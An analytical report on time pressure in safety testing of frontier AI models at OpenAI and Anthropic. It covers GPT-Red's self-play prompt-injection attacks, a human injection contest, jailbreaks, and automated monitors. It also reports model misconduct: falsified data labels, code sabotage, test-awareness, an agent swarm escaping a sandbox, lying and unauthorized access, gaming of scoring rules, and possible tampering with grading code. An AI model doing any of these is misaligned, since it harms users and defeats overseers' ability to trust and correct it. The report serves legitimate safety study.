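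More frequent releases must account for some of the change. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, nearly two months after GPT-5.6 became generally available, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. At that pace, a team that tests one model at a time could spend eight weeks on each, about a third of the roughly 26 weeks spent on GPT-4. The cut from 26 weeks to one is much larger, so the pace of releases alone would not have forced OpenAI to reduce testing to days. A company may release models more often because its rivals do, in which case this explanation partly overlaps with the first.

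Some records would help separate the explanations. The hours that experts worked on each model would show whether automation replaced their work or the company simply did less of it. Internal schedules would show whether managers moved launch dates after a rival's announcement. The GPT-4o party is a small piece of evidence about scheduling. It suggests that OpenAI fixed the launch date before it knew the test results, which better tools and smaller steps do not explain. It does not show whether OpenAI chose the date in response to a competitor.

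OpenAI cut back expert testing of o3 and may have stopped running fine-tuning tests on its newer models. Pressure to launch is the best explanation, and competition probably accounted for much of that pressure, though the main evidence for this is the testers' impressions.

### Short access and long delays in 2026

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. Its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around those safeguards that works for more than a single request. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that other outside red-teamers confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

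This case can support either side of an argument about testing time. Six hours were enough to find an important flaw, so even short testing by skilled people is worthwhile. But AISI had no second test after the repair, though one might have taken only a few more days.

The outside testing of GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is better documented. Apollo Research, an organization that looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On two of those days, Apollo had fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

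Three days were enough to generate a lot of data but not to interpret it. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be undergoing a test, which may be why it behaved well. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. With more time, Apollo could have built more convincing scenarios. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude models have also had only short access.

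AISI's work on Astra shows that experts can add to safety testing even when models run the tests. OpenAI had planted forbidden targets in a set of very hard hacking problems, and Astra never attacked them. AISI wrote a different scenario, based on recent real cases, in which the model had failed at a hacking task and seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software projects. Explicitly restricting internet access reduced this to 2 of 500. All of these runs took place in a simulation run by other models, and Astra sometimes suspected this. AISI was still running follow-up experiments to find out how much that mattered when OpenAI released the model.

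OpenAI's own tests relied far more on computation. The company ran attacks with GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming system, and had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Another model simulated the responses of the software tools, and an automated monitor looked for misbehavior. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as serious, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At five minutes per run, people would have needed about 4,500 hours to read Astra's runs alone. No human team was likely to do that before a launch, so this method mostly adds to what experts did before. Elsewhere in the testing, models have taken over work that people used to do.

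The best evidence that OpenAI's releases have not simply become faster and faster comes from the same months. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found signs that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also slowed the release of Astra to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

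OpenAI accepted expensive delays while its rivals kept working. The delays allowed more safety work, most of it automatable, but the outside experts at Apollo still had no more than three days for testing. Much of the effort went into isolating the systems where models train and into automated monitoring, which OpenAI estimated takes about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. People review the monitor's most serious alarms, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

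At the end of September, OpenAI went further and canceled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, as the company confirmed in Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorization and whether it reported its actions accurately.

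The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal tests can stop a launch even at a company in a hurry. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had been releasing models very quickly, with GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two smaller GPT-6 models later that month. Frequent releases leave less time to test each model, but they also make it easier to abandon one that fails. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it lost only the improvement, and it released GPT-6.2 by November 19.

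### Robinson's criticism and the call for rules

David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches during three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He described his colleagues as smart and hardworking, but wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" it was not taking the care needed. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

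Besides the number of testing days, Robinson criticized how slowly people responded to an alarm. In a Chinese account of his essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he recalls a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm and nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI allowed in its August statement. More computation would not have fixed the problem, because the delay was in the human response. He also wrote that people were too busy sprinting to consider major changes, and concluded that pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company.

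OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. A spokesperson added that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The company did not say how much time the outside testers would get.

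Robinson had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, so he understood the policy. But his essay is one person's judgment of the company's culture, and he did not attribute the sprint to any particular rival.

A month earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had expressed a similar view of the pace in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared a set of safety standards. He wanted policies like the Preparedness Framework to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

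Pachocki also gave some of the clearest evidence of competitive motives at OpenAI. He said the company directs its research toward AI that improves itself because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but that he was not recommending such acceleration to the research community as a whole. This fits the argument about competition, in which a company pursues something it would not recommend to everyone. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, pointed out an unresolved tension in the essay, since Pachocki's strongest reason for training smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI.

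OpenAI has since asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and written that if certain safety standards can't be met without slowing the growth of capabilities, the standards should come first. The request fits the idea that OpenAI would find it easier to wait if others had to wait too, though an established company may have other reasons to favor regulation, including the burden it places on smaller competitors.

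In late November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Slower releases would give testers more time only if the requirements called for their work. Pachocki did not propose a minimum number of days or expert hours.

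## Red-teaming by people and by OpenAI's GPT-Red

Developers recruit human red-teamers by hiring crowd workers through data-labeling platforms, employing in-house specialists and offering prizes to outside experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions all three.

Early red-teaming relied heavily on crowd workers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 attacks that crowd workers had made on language models. Automation began the same year with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to flag tens of thousands of offensive replies. A system like this finds only what its classifier can recognize, and OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, has a similar limit.

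### A contest for human attackers

Much of today's red-teaming concerns prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in which 464 people tried this on 13 models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 41 scenarios. In each one, contestants read a conversation between a user and an agent and received a harmful goal, such as making the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. Contestants wrote text for one designated spot, watched what the agent did and revised the text as often as they liked. When an attack seemed to work, they submitted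 it. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model checked that the agent's reply had not revealed the attack.

Contestants made 271,588 attempts, an average of about 585 each, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The prize money was $40,000, or about $86 per contestant and less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the cost of organizing the contest and running the models. Even so, some skilled labor is clearly much cheaper than the $400 an hour assumed earlier for expert testers.

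A few contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person wrote a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Many more hours from average contestants might not have produced that template.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (July 2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, gives two main reasons for automating red-teaming: human exercises take a long time to design and run, and they do not produce enough varied attacks to train a model to resist them.

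Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, the technical paper, explain that the system learned through self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. One round goes as follows:

1. The training system picks an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and a defending model to carry it out. It also picks a harmful goal and the one place where the attacker may insert material, for example a single search result.
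2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it.
4. The defender does the task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender takes the harmful action. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
5. Training adjusts both models so that the rewarded behavior becomes more likely.

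The defender's reward also depends on doing the user's task, so it cannot do well by refusing everything. As defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders.

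OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Much of GPT-Red's output adds to what people did before, because human red-teamers could not have written so many attacks.

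GPT-Red also found more working attacks when it could use more compute on each scenario, so safety work on this one problem clearly responds to compute. Jensen and colleagues' $\alpha$ measures that response, but the results do not give a value for $\alpha$.

### GPT-Red against people

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of the Gray Swan contest, which differ from those GPT-Red trained on. The target was an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%.

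That gap is very large, but the two sides did not put in equal effort. GPT-5.1 joined the contest late and drew the fewest attempts of any model. Contestants divided their time among 13 models whose names they could not see. GPT-5.1 was also an easier target than OpenAI's newer models because it had not trained against strong automated attackers.

In the same test, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people, without GPT-Red's special training and with only one attack per scenario. This result may matter more for the cost of labor, because a developer could have matched the contestants' success rate with a model it already had. The special training helped most with difficult targets. When OpenAI had both models try to steal data from a coding agent in ten test scenarios, they made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

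OpenAI also reports that the training made GPT-5.6 Sol more resistant to direct prompt injections, in which a message to the model tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for these attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct prompt injections.

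The 0.05% figure comes from testing against the same attacker that was used in training. GPT-5.6 did worse on indirect attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training, including the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and all attacks involving certain types of task. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test, although grading errors may explain some of the failures. In the rebuilt contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. The contestants' attacks all failed, but those attacks were old, and people attacking GPT-5.6 directly might find new ones that work.

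Success rates also depend heavily on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In one of Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5 on coding tasks, an automated attacker succeeded in 0.31% of its attempts. But it had 200 attempts at each scenario, and it succeeded at least once in 7 of the 40 scenarios, or 17.5%. The scenario rate matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

Automation also did better in an earlier study, but that study compared people who used automated tools with people who did not. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 hacking challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The first group ran programs to send their attacks, and in 187 of the 347 automated cases they also worked by hand.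 People who could write such programs were probably better attackers to begin with.

The method for sorting sessions may have widened the difference. Mulla and colleagues started by labeling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after ten tries counted as a manual failure. Successful manual attacks were often faster than automated ones, by a factor of 5.2 in some challenges that required creative reasoning. Mulla and colleagues worked at Dreadnode, the security company that hosts the challenges and builds automated red-teaming tools.

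*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. Human contestants collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios the paper compared, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

### Failures without a scoring rule

Gaikwad's objection applies to all of these comparisons because the organizers decided in advance what counted as success. Wallace and colleagues say the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

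Some evidence suggests that models can invent attacks too. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a class of attack that worked about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Gray Swan's contestants used a strategy that Dziemian and colleagues call by the same name, which had the highest success rate of the 27 they identified. If the two are the same, models can discover such attacks through self-play, and people can discover them without a very large training run.

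But finding a new way to reach a known goal is different from noticing a harm that nobody had listed. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red achieved all three of the goals people had chosen for it, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and canceling another customer's order. If the agent had also given customers bad advice about allergies, nothing in those goals would have led GPT-Red to report it.

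In testing Sonnet 5, Anthropic found a failure that is harder to score. Its policy experts reviewed long conversations about disordered eating and noticed that Sonnet 5 was slightly more likely than its predecessor to bring up a user's body mass index or calorie needs unnecessarily. The replies were generally supportive, so a simple check for harmful content could easily have passed them. Now that the experts have described the problem, Anthropic could write a test for it and have models run it thousands of times.

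As with AISI's scenario for GPT-6 Astra, the human contribution was to work out what to look for.

People also have to check the scoring rules. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the rules barred a defender from using emojis or symbols. An attacking model asked it to reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so the attacker got its reward although nothing had gone wrong. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. In a large training run, one bad rule can affect many rewards before anyone notices.

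### Bug bounties and other human testing

OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red. It reports that for GPT-5.6, expert humans and external testers looked for gaps in the safeguards, while an automated search for universal jailbreaks used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. At an assumed $1.50 per hour, that search cost about $1.05 million. The same money would pay for more than 2,600 hours of expert work at $400 an hour, so automation on this scale is not a way to save on wages.

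Since Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic has worked with Gray Swan on bug bounties, a form of human testing that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The bounty that included Sonnet 5 lasted a week and covered 11 new scenarios, and the participating experts did not know which models they were attacking. Only 0.19% of attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded, compared with 1.41% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and 3.08% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Claude models ran without the extra protections that Anthropic builds into its products, while other companies' models kept any protections they normally have.

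These rates imply that human attacks become more expensive as models improve, even if wages stay the same. If a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed and each attempt takes $m$ minutes, the average time per success is

$$T = \frac{m}{p}.$$

At two minutes per attempt, a successful attack took 2.4 hours of work against Sonnet 4.6 and 17.5 hours against Sonnet 5. In a bounty, contestants do most of this extra work unpaid, because they earn nothing for failed attempts. The best contestants may stop taking part unless the prizes grow.

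Tests built from human attacks also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic is retiring one such test as its main prompt injection benchmark because Claude models have scored close to the maximum on it for several releases. The replacement contains 1,130 attacks from a newer contest, and people will presumably have to write another set when models learn to resist those.

One kind of human test cannot replace the others, either. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 tied in the bounty, at 0.19%, but their results differed widely when Anthropic tested them on web browsing, using attacks by professional red-teamers. Before Anthropic added its safeguards, 31.5% of those attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

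When testing Sonnet 5, Anthropic skipped expert red-teaming on biological risks because the model was not among its most capable.

### Red-teaming as a job

Automation changes the work of the people who remain. A single operator used an agent built by Dreadnode to run 674 attacks on a Meta model, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. The article predicts that the valuable skill will be triage, or deciding which of several hundred findings point to a real danger. Nobody had formally compared the agent with experts, but Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper describing it, said skilled people still do better at deception that depends heavily on context and at attacking new kinds of systems.

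Researchers who study this labor worry about the workers as well as the results. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares red-teaming to content moderation and argues that automation should complement human judgment and protect workers' expertise and well-being. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workshop on how to expand red-teaming while protecting the people who do it. Anthropic says its contracts with data-labeling platforms include wellness standards for crowd workers.

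Replacing human red-teamers could be good for them if it spares them from reading disturbing material. GPT-Red has probably done little to spare them so far, because OpenAI has trained it more on prompt injection than on getting models to produce forbidden content. Tricking an agent into changing a price is presumably less upsetting than getting a model to describe abuse.

Automation may also make it harder to become an expert, as Catalini and colleagues warn. Beginners in red-teaming can learn by finding easy attacks, but GPT-5.5 can already find many of those.

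### Replaced at OpenAI, kept at Anthropic

OpenAI has replaced much of the human work of writing prompt injection attacks, and this looks like an improvement. GPT-Red finds more attacks than the contestants did, and GPT-5.6 is much harder to hijack as a result. OpenAI says people are still involved in its other red-teaming, but its announcement gives no staff numbers or hours, so the company could reduce that work without outsiders noticing. Anthropic has kept its human testing for prompt injection and expanded it with the bounties.

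OpenAI says it built GPT-Red to keep pace with more capable models, and does not mention rivals. If competition played a part, it probably led both OpenAI and Anthropic to spend more on this problem. Businesses have good reason not to let an agent handle their email or payments if a stranger can take control of it, and Anthropic publishes its bounty results next to its rivals' scores. This resembles the market in Tsoy's model, where firms invest in safety because it helps them win customers.

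## Claude Opus 4.6 and safety evaluation under time pressure

Anthropic disclosed in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had been short of time and that it had used the model to repair the tests used to evaluate it.

### A model that debugs its own tests

Evaluation infrastructure is the software that sets up each task on an isolated computer, gives the model its tools, records what the model does and grades the result. A fault in any of these steps can change the score even when the model is the same. For example, if a grading program rejects correct answers because of their format, a capable model looks weak.

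In one of Anthropic's tests, the result depended heavily on the scaffold, the software through which a model plans its work and uses tools. The task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on AI chips. Opus 4.6 made it up to 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours for a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours for a 300-fold one. The model therefore seemed to match about a day of expert work with the standard scaffold and more than a working week with the experimental one.

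Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding agent Claude Code, to debug the evaluation infrastructure, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. The work suits a coding model because a broken test usually produces error messages and an engineer can often see quickly whether a fix works.

Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the software that measures its abilities. A small change to a grading script could lower the model's scores on dangerous tasks, and the developer would then conclude that the model needed fewer safeguards. Anthropic also warned that teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand while development schedules remain compressed.

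Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6. It considers models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence may come from tests that the model helped repair. But Anthropic also drew on reports from staff who used the model, a review of the model's training data, and outside testing. It also had an older model, Opus 4.5, run and score the main automated audit of Opus 4.6's behavior. Anthropic said it was monitoring the problem and developing mitigations, which it did not describe.

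Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.6 had deliberately done badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher read the ones it flagged. They found no deliberate underperformance, though Anthropic acknowledged that this method could miss subtle cases. The check also covers only behavior during a test, so it would miss a change to the code that grades the test. People could address much of this weakness with little labor if they read every change to the grading code and left other repairs to the model.

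Models have also started to take over the checking of results. Anthropic tried a new Claude-based analysis of its tests of AI research ability, which found that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions on two kernel tasks. People had found the same problem with Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts, so the analysis did as well as human readers, at least on a fault they had already described. It also found grading failures and other infrastructure faults. Anthropic believed these did not affect its overall view of Opus 4.6, partly because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best score.

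### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to its abilities. A model reaches the policy's AI R&D-4 threshold when it could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. The concern is that such models could speed up AI development until the company's methods for assessing risk no longer worked. Anthropic had built tests of machine-learning work to show that its models were still below the threshold.

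By February 2026 most of those tests were saturated, meaning that models scored so high that the tests could no longer show that a dangerous ability was absent. Opus 4.6 sped up a program for training a small language model by a factor of 34, when the cutoff was a factor of 4. On a suite of research tasks it scored 0.612, just over the cutoff of 0.6. It still fell short on a few tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66% of the harder test cases and needed 90%. Anthropic stopped using the automated tests to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, and relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

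Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 lists a staff survey as early as May 2025. Such surveys were then one source of evidence among several, but the decision about Claude Opus 4.6 largely depended on one.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6, given three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools, would more likely than not be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

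Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely." Several had given other answers that seemed to contradict this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the final result as 0 of 16. Asking people about contradictory answers is reasonable, but following up with only these five could only lower the number who thought the model met the threshold.

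The rest of the survey was less reassuring. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Several believed it had enough "raw power" for entry-level research and sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day with some human help. They said it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic said its case that the model had not reached the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model.

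A quick survey mainly saved time, because the labor for a better study would have cost far less than delaying the model. If each of the 16 had spent a 40-hour week trying to hand their real work to the model and recording where it failed, the 640 hours would have cost $256,000 at $400 an hour. On the earlier assumptions about revenue, delaying a new model by a week in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $31 million, though probably less in February, when Anthropic's revenue was lower.

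The ruling had limited practical effect. Crossing the threshold would have required a security standard that Opus 4.6 already met and a written case explaining the risks from misaligned goals and how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on a difficult and subjective judgment. It published the Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, shortly after the launch.

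### METR's review

Anthropic relied on the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, checked this argument using unpublished material, including the survey's questions. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) takes into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

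METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from those months when it decided to release the model.

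A major problem was that the lowest answer on offer was "unlikely," which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely," and the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage. Its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately.

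METR considered the small sample a minor weakness. The main weakness was that the question showed only whether respondents put the chance above 50%. Asking 1,000 employees would have given Anthropic a more precise estimate of how many did, but it still would not know whether the others put the chance at 2% or 40%.

The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers. Its introduction told staff that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model required a higher safety level, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure in a follow-up conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of those conversations but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure.

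METR found a mistake in how Anthropic reported the result. One of the five people it contacted had never directly said that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different." The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer the question.

Anthropic's overall argument was also incomplete, because it ruled out only the full automation of AI research. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people chose only the direction of research. Progress might then speed up enormously even though no model had fully replaced a researcher. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, though it thought Anthropic was probably right about this.

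Anthropic had the power to veto the review's publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. METR wants to remove this power from future agreements.

The review officially began on March 6, and METR (2026) published it nine weeks later, on May 8. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not make generally available, and released Opus 4.7. Both were more capable than Opus 4.6, so METR's conclusions did not cover them. Opus 4.8 followed Opus 4.7 by only six weeks. Frequent releases can therefore leave a careful human review out of date even if nobody shortens it.

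### Days for outside testers

Before the release, the UK's AISI had three working days to test an early version of Opus 4.6. AISI looked for attempts by the model to sabotage AI safety research and found none. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which one was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Its good behavior is harder to interpret because it recognized tests better while mentioning them less. AISI cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

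The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week each for its biology and cybersecurity tests. It found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software during the cybersecurity tests.

Apollo Research got its first version of the model on January 24 and another on January 26, less than two weeks before the system card came out. It saw no egregious misalignment, but the model's output often included statements that it might be in a test. Apollo decided it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. It reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra seven months later.

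Zvi Mowshowitz argued that three days are enough only for limited automated tests. He worried that Anthropic might be interested only in outside testing that fits in that time, and noted that AISI seemed to have had just ten hours of manual testing with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Even so, he thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6.

Short tests can accomplish more than Mowshowitz suggests, since AISI later broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. His criticism applies more to work like Apollo's, which called for further experiments.

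Anthropic called its safety evaluation of Opus 4.6 the most comprehensive it had yet attempted. When a congressional candidate asked why it had released the model despite Apollo's statement, Anthropic's Sam Bowman pointed to the other 75 or so pages of the alignment assessment and said the company had studied this model from more angles than any model in history. Both his claim and the complaint about time could be true, because a company can run more kinds of tests and still give people too few days to interpret them. Anthropic also volunteered the information about Apollo and the debugging, and another developer could do the same things without disclosing them.

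### Later models and a new safety policy

Time pressure came up again with Opus 4.7 in April. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the new system card's alignment section to review, along with internal Slack discussions. The review, quoted in *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, confirmed that the section disclosed the main internal concerns. But it added that the assessment "was assembled under real time pressure" and had less evidence from internal use than some earlier assessments. Anthropic broadly agreed.

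A model can read confidential discussions that a company would not show to outsiders, so this kind of review could be useful. But Mythos Preview only had to judge whether the section fairly summarized Anthropic's findings, which might themselves be wrong. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested giving the model summaries distorted to various degrees to see whether it would object. Without such a test, approval from a developer's own model is weak evidence.

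For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed its staff again and used a capability index, which combines many test results to show how fast its models are improving. To find out whether AI was behind a recent acceleration, it also interviewed the people who had made the advances, a step that cheaper computing cannot replace. The interviewees confirmed that models had not helped significantly. Early reports that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions did not hold up either. Anthropic considered the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details were sensitive.

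Some later models needed less new evidence because Anthropic could compare them with a stronger one. In May, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, and in July it found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons save labor by limiting the hardest judgments to models that advance the frontier, such as Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5. But an error in judging the stronger model carries over to every model that Anthropic compares with it.

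Anthropic reported more uncertainty for Fable 5.1 after disclosures of incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Such incidents make it harder to assume that a model is safe to use on its own tests, though they do not show that a model has tampered with its scores.

Anthropic's safety policy also changed during this period. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dates from February 24, 2026, and Mythos Preview was the first model evaluated under it, according to *Overview*, a wiki about that model's system card. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report, and he thought it should at least do so next time. He also noted that the August report covered events only up to July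 15, which he considered a long gap at the current pace.

Outside review grew anyway. METR (2026) reviewed the Sabotage Risk Report in March, with access to the unredacted text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR published a further assessment of Anthropic in November. But both of its reviews concerning Opus 4.6 came after the release, so METR could correct Anthropic's reasoning but could no longer delay the launch.

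### Saturation, staff and competition

Saturation best explains the survey. The automated tests were no longer informative, so Anthropic turned to people, and it expected to rely more on expert judgment in the future. The argument about expert labor predicts nearly the opposite. Chris Painter of METR wrote at the time that developers were left with quick surveys of researchers or slow, expensive experiments. Anthropic chose a quick survey for AI research, although for biology it also ran trials with human participants.

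Anthropic mentioned compressed schedules but did not say why they were compressed, and saturation does not explain the hurry. Miles Brundage, answering the same question as Bowman, attributed the release to Anthropic's wish to stay commercially relevant, fierce competition and the lack of meaningful minimum safety requirements. Painter similarly wrote that a developer that stops on its own has reason to fear that a less cautious rival will benefit. Both are well informed, but neither identified a decision that Anthropic changed because of a rival.

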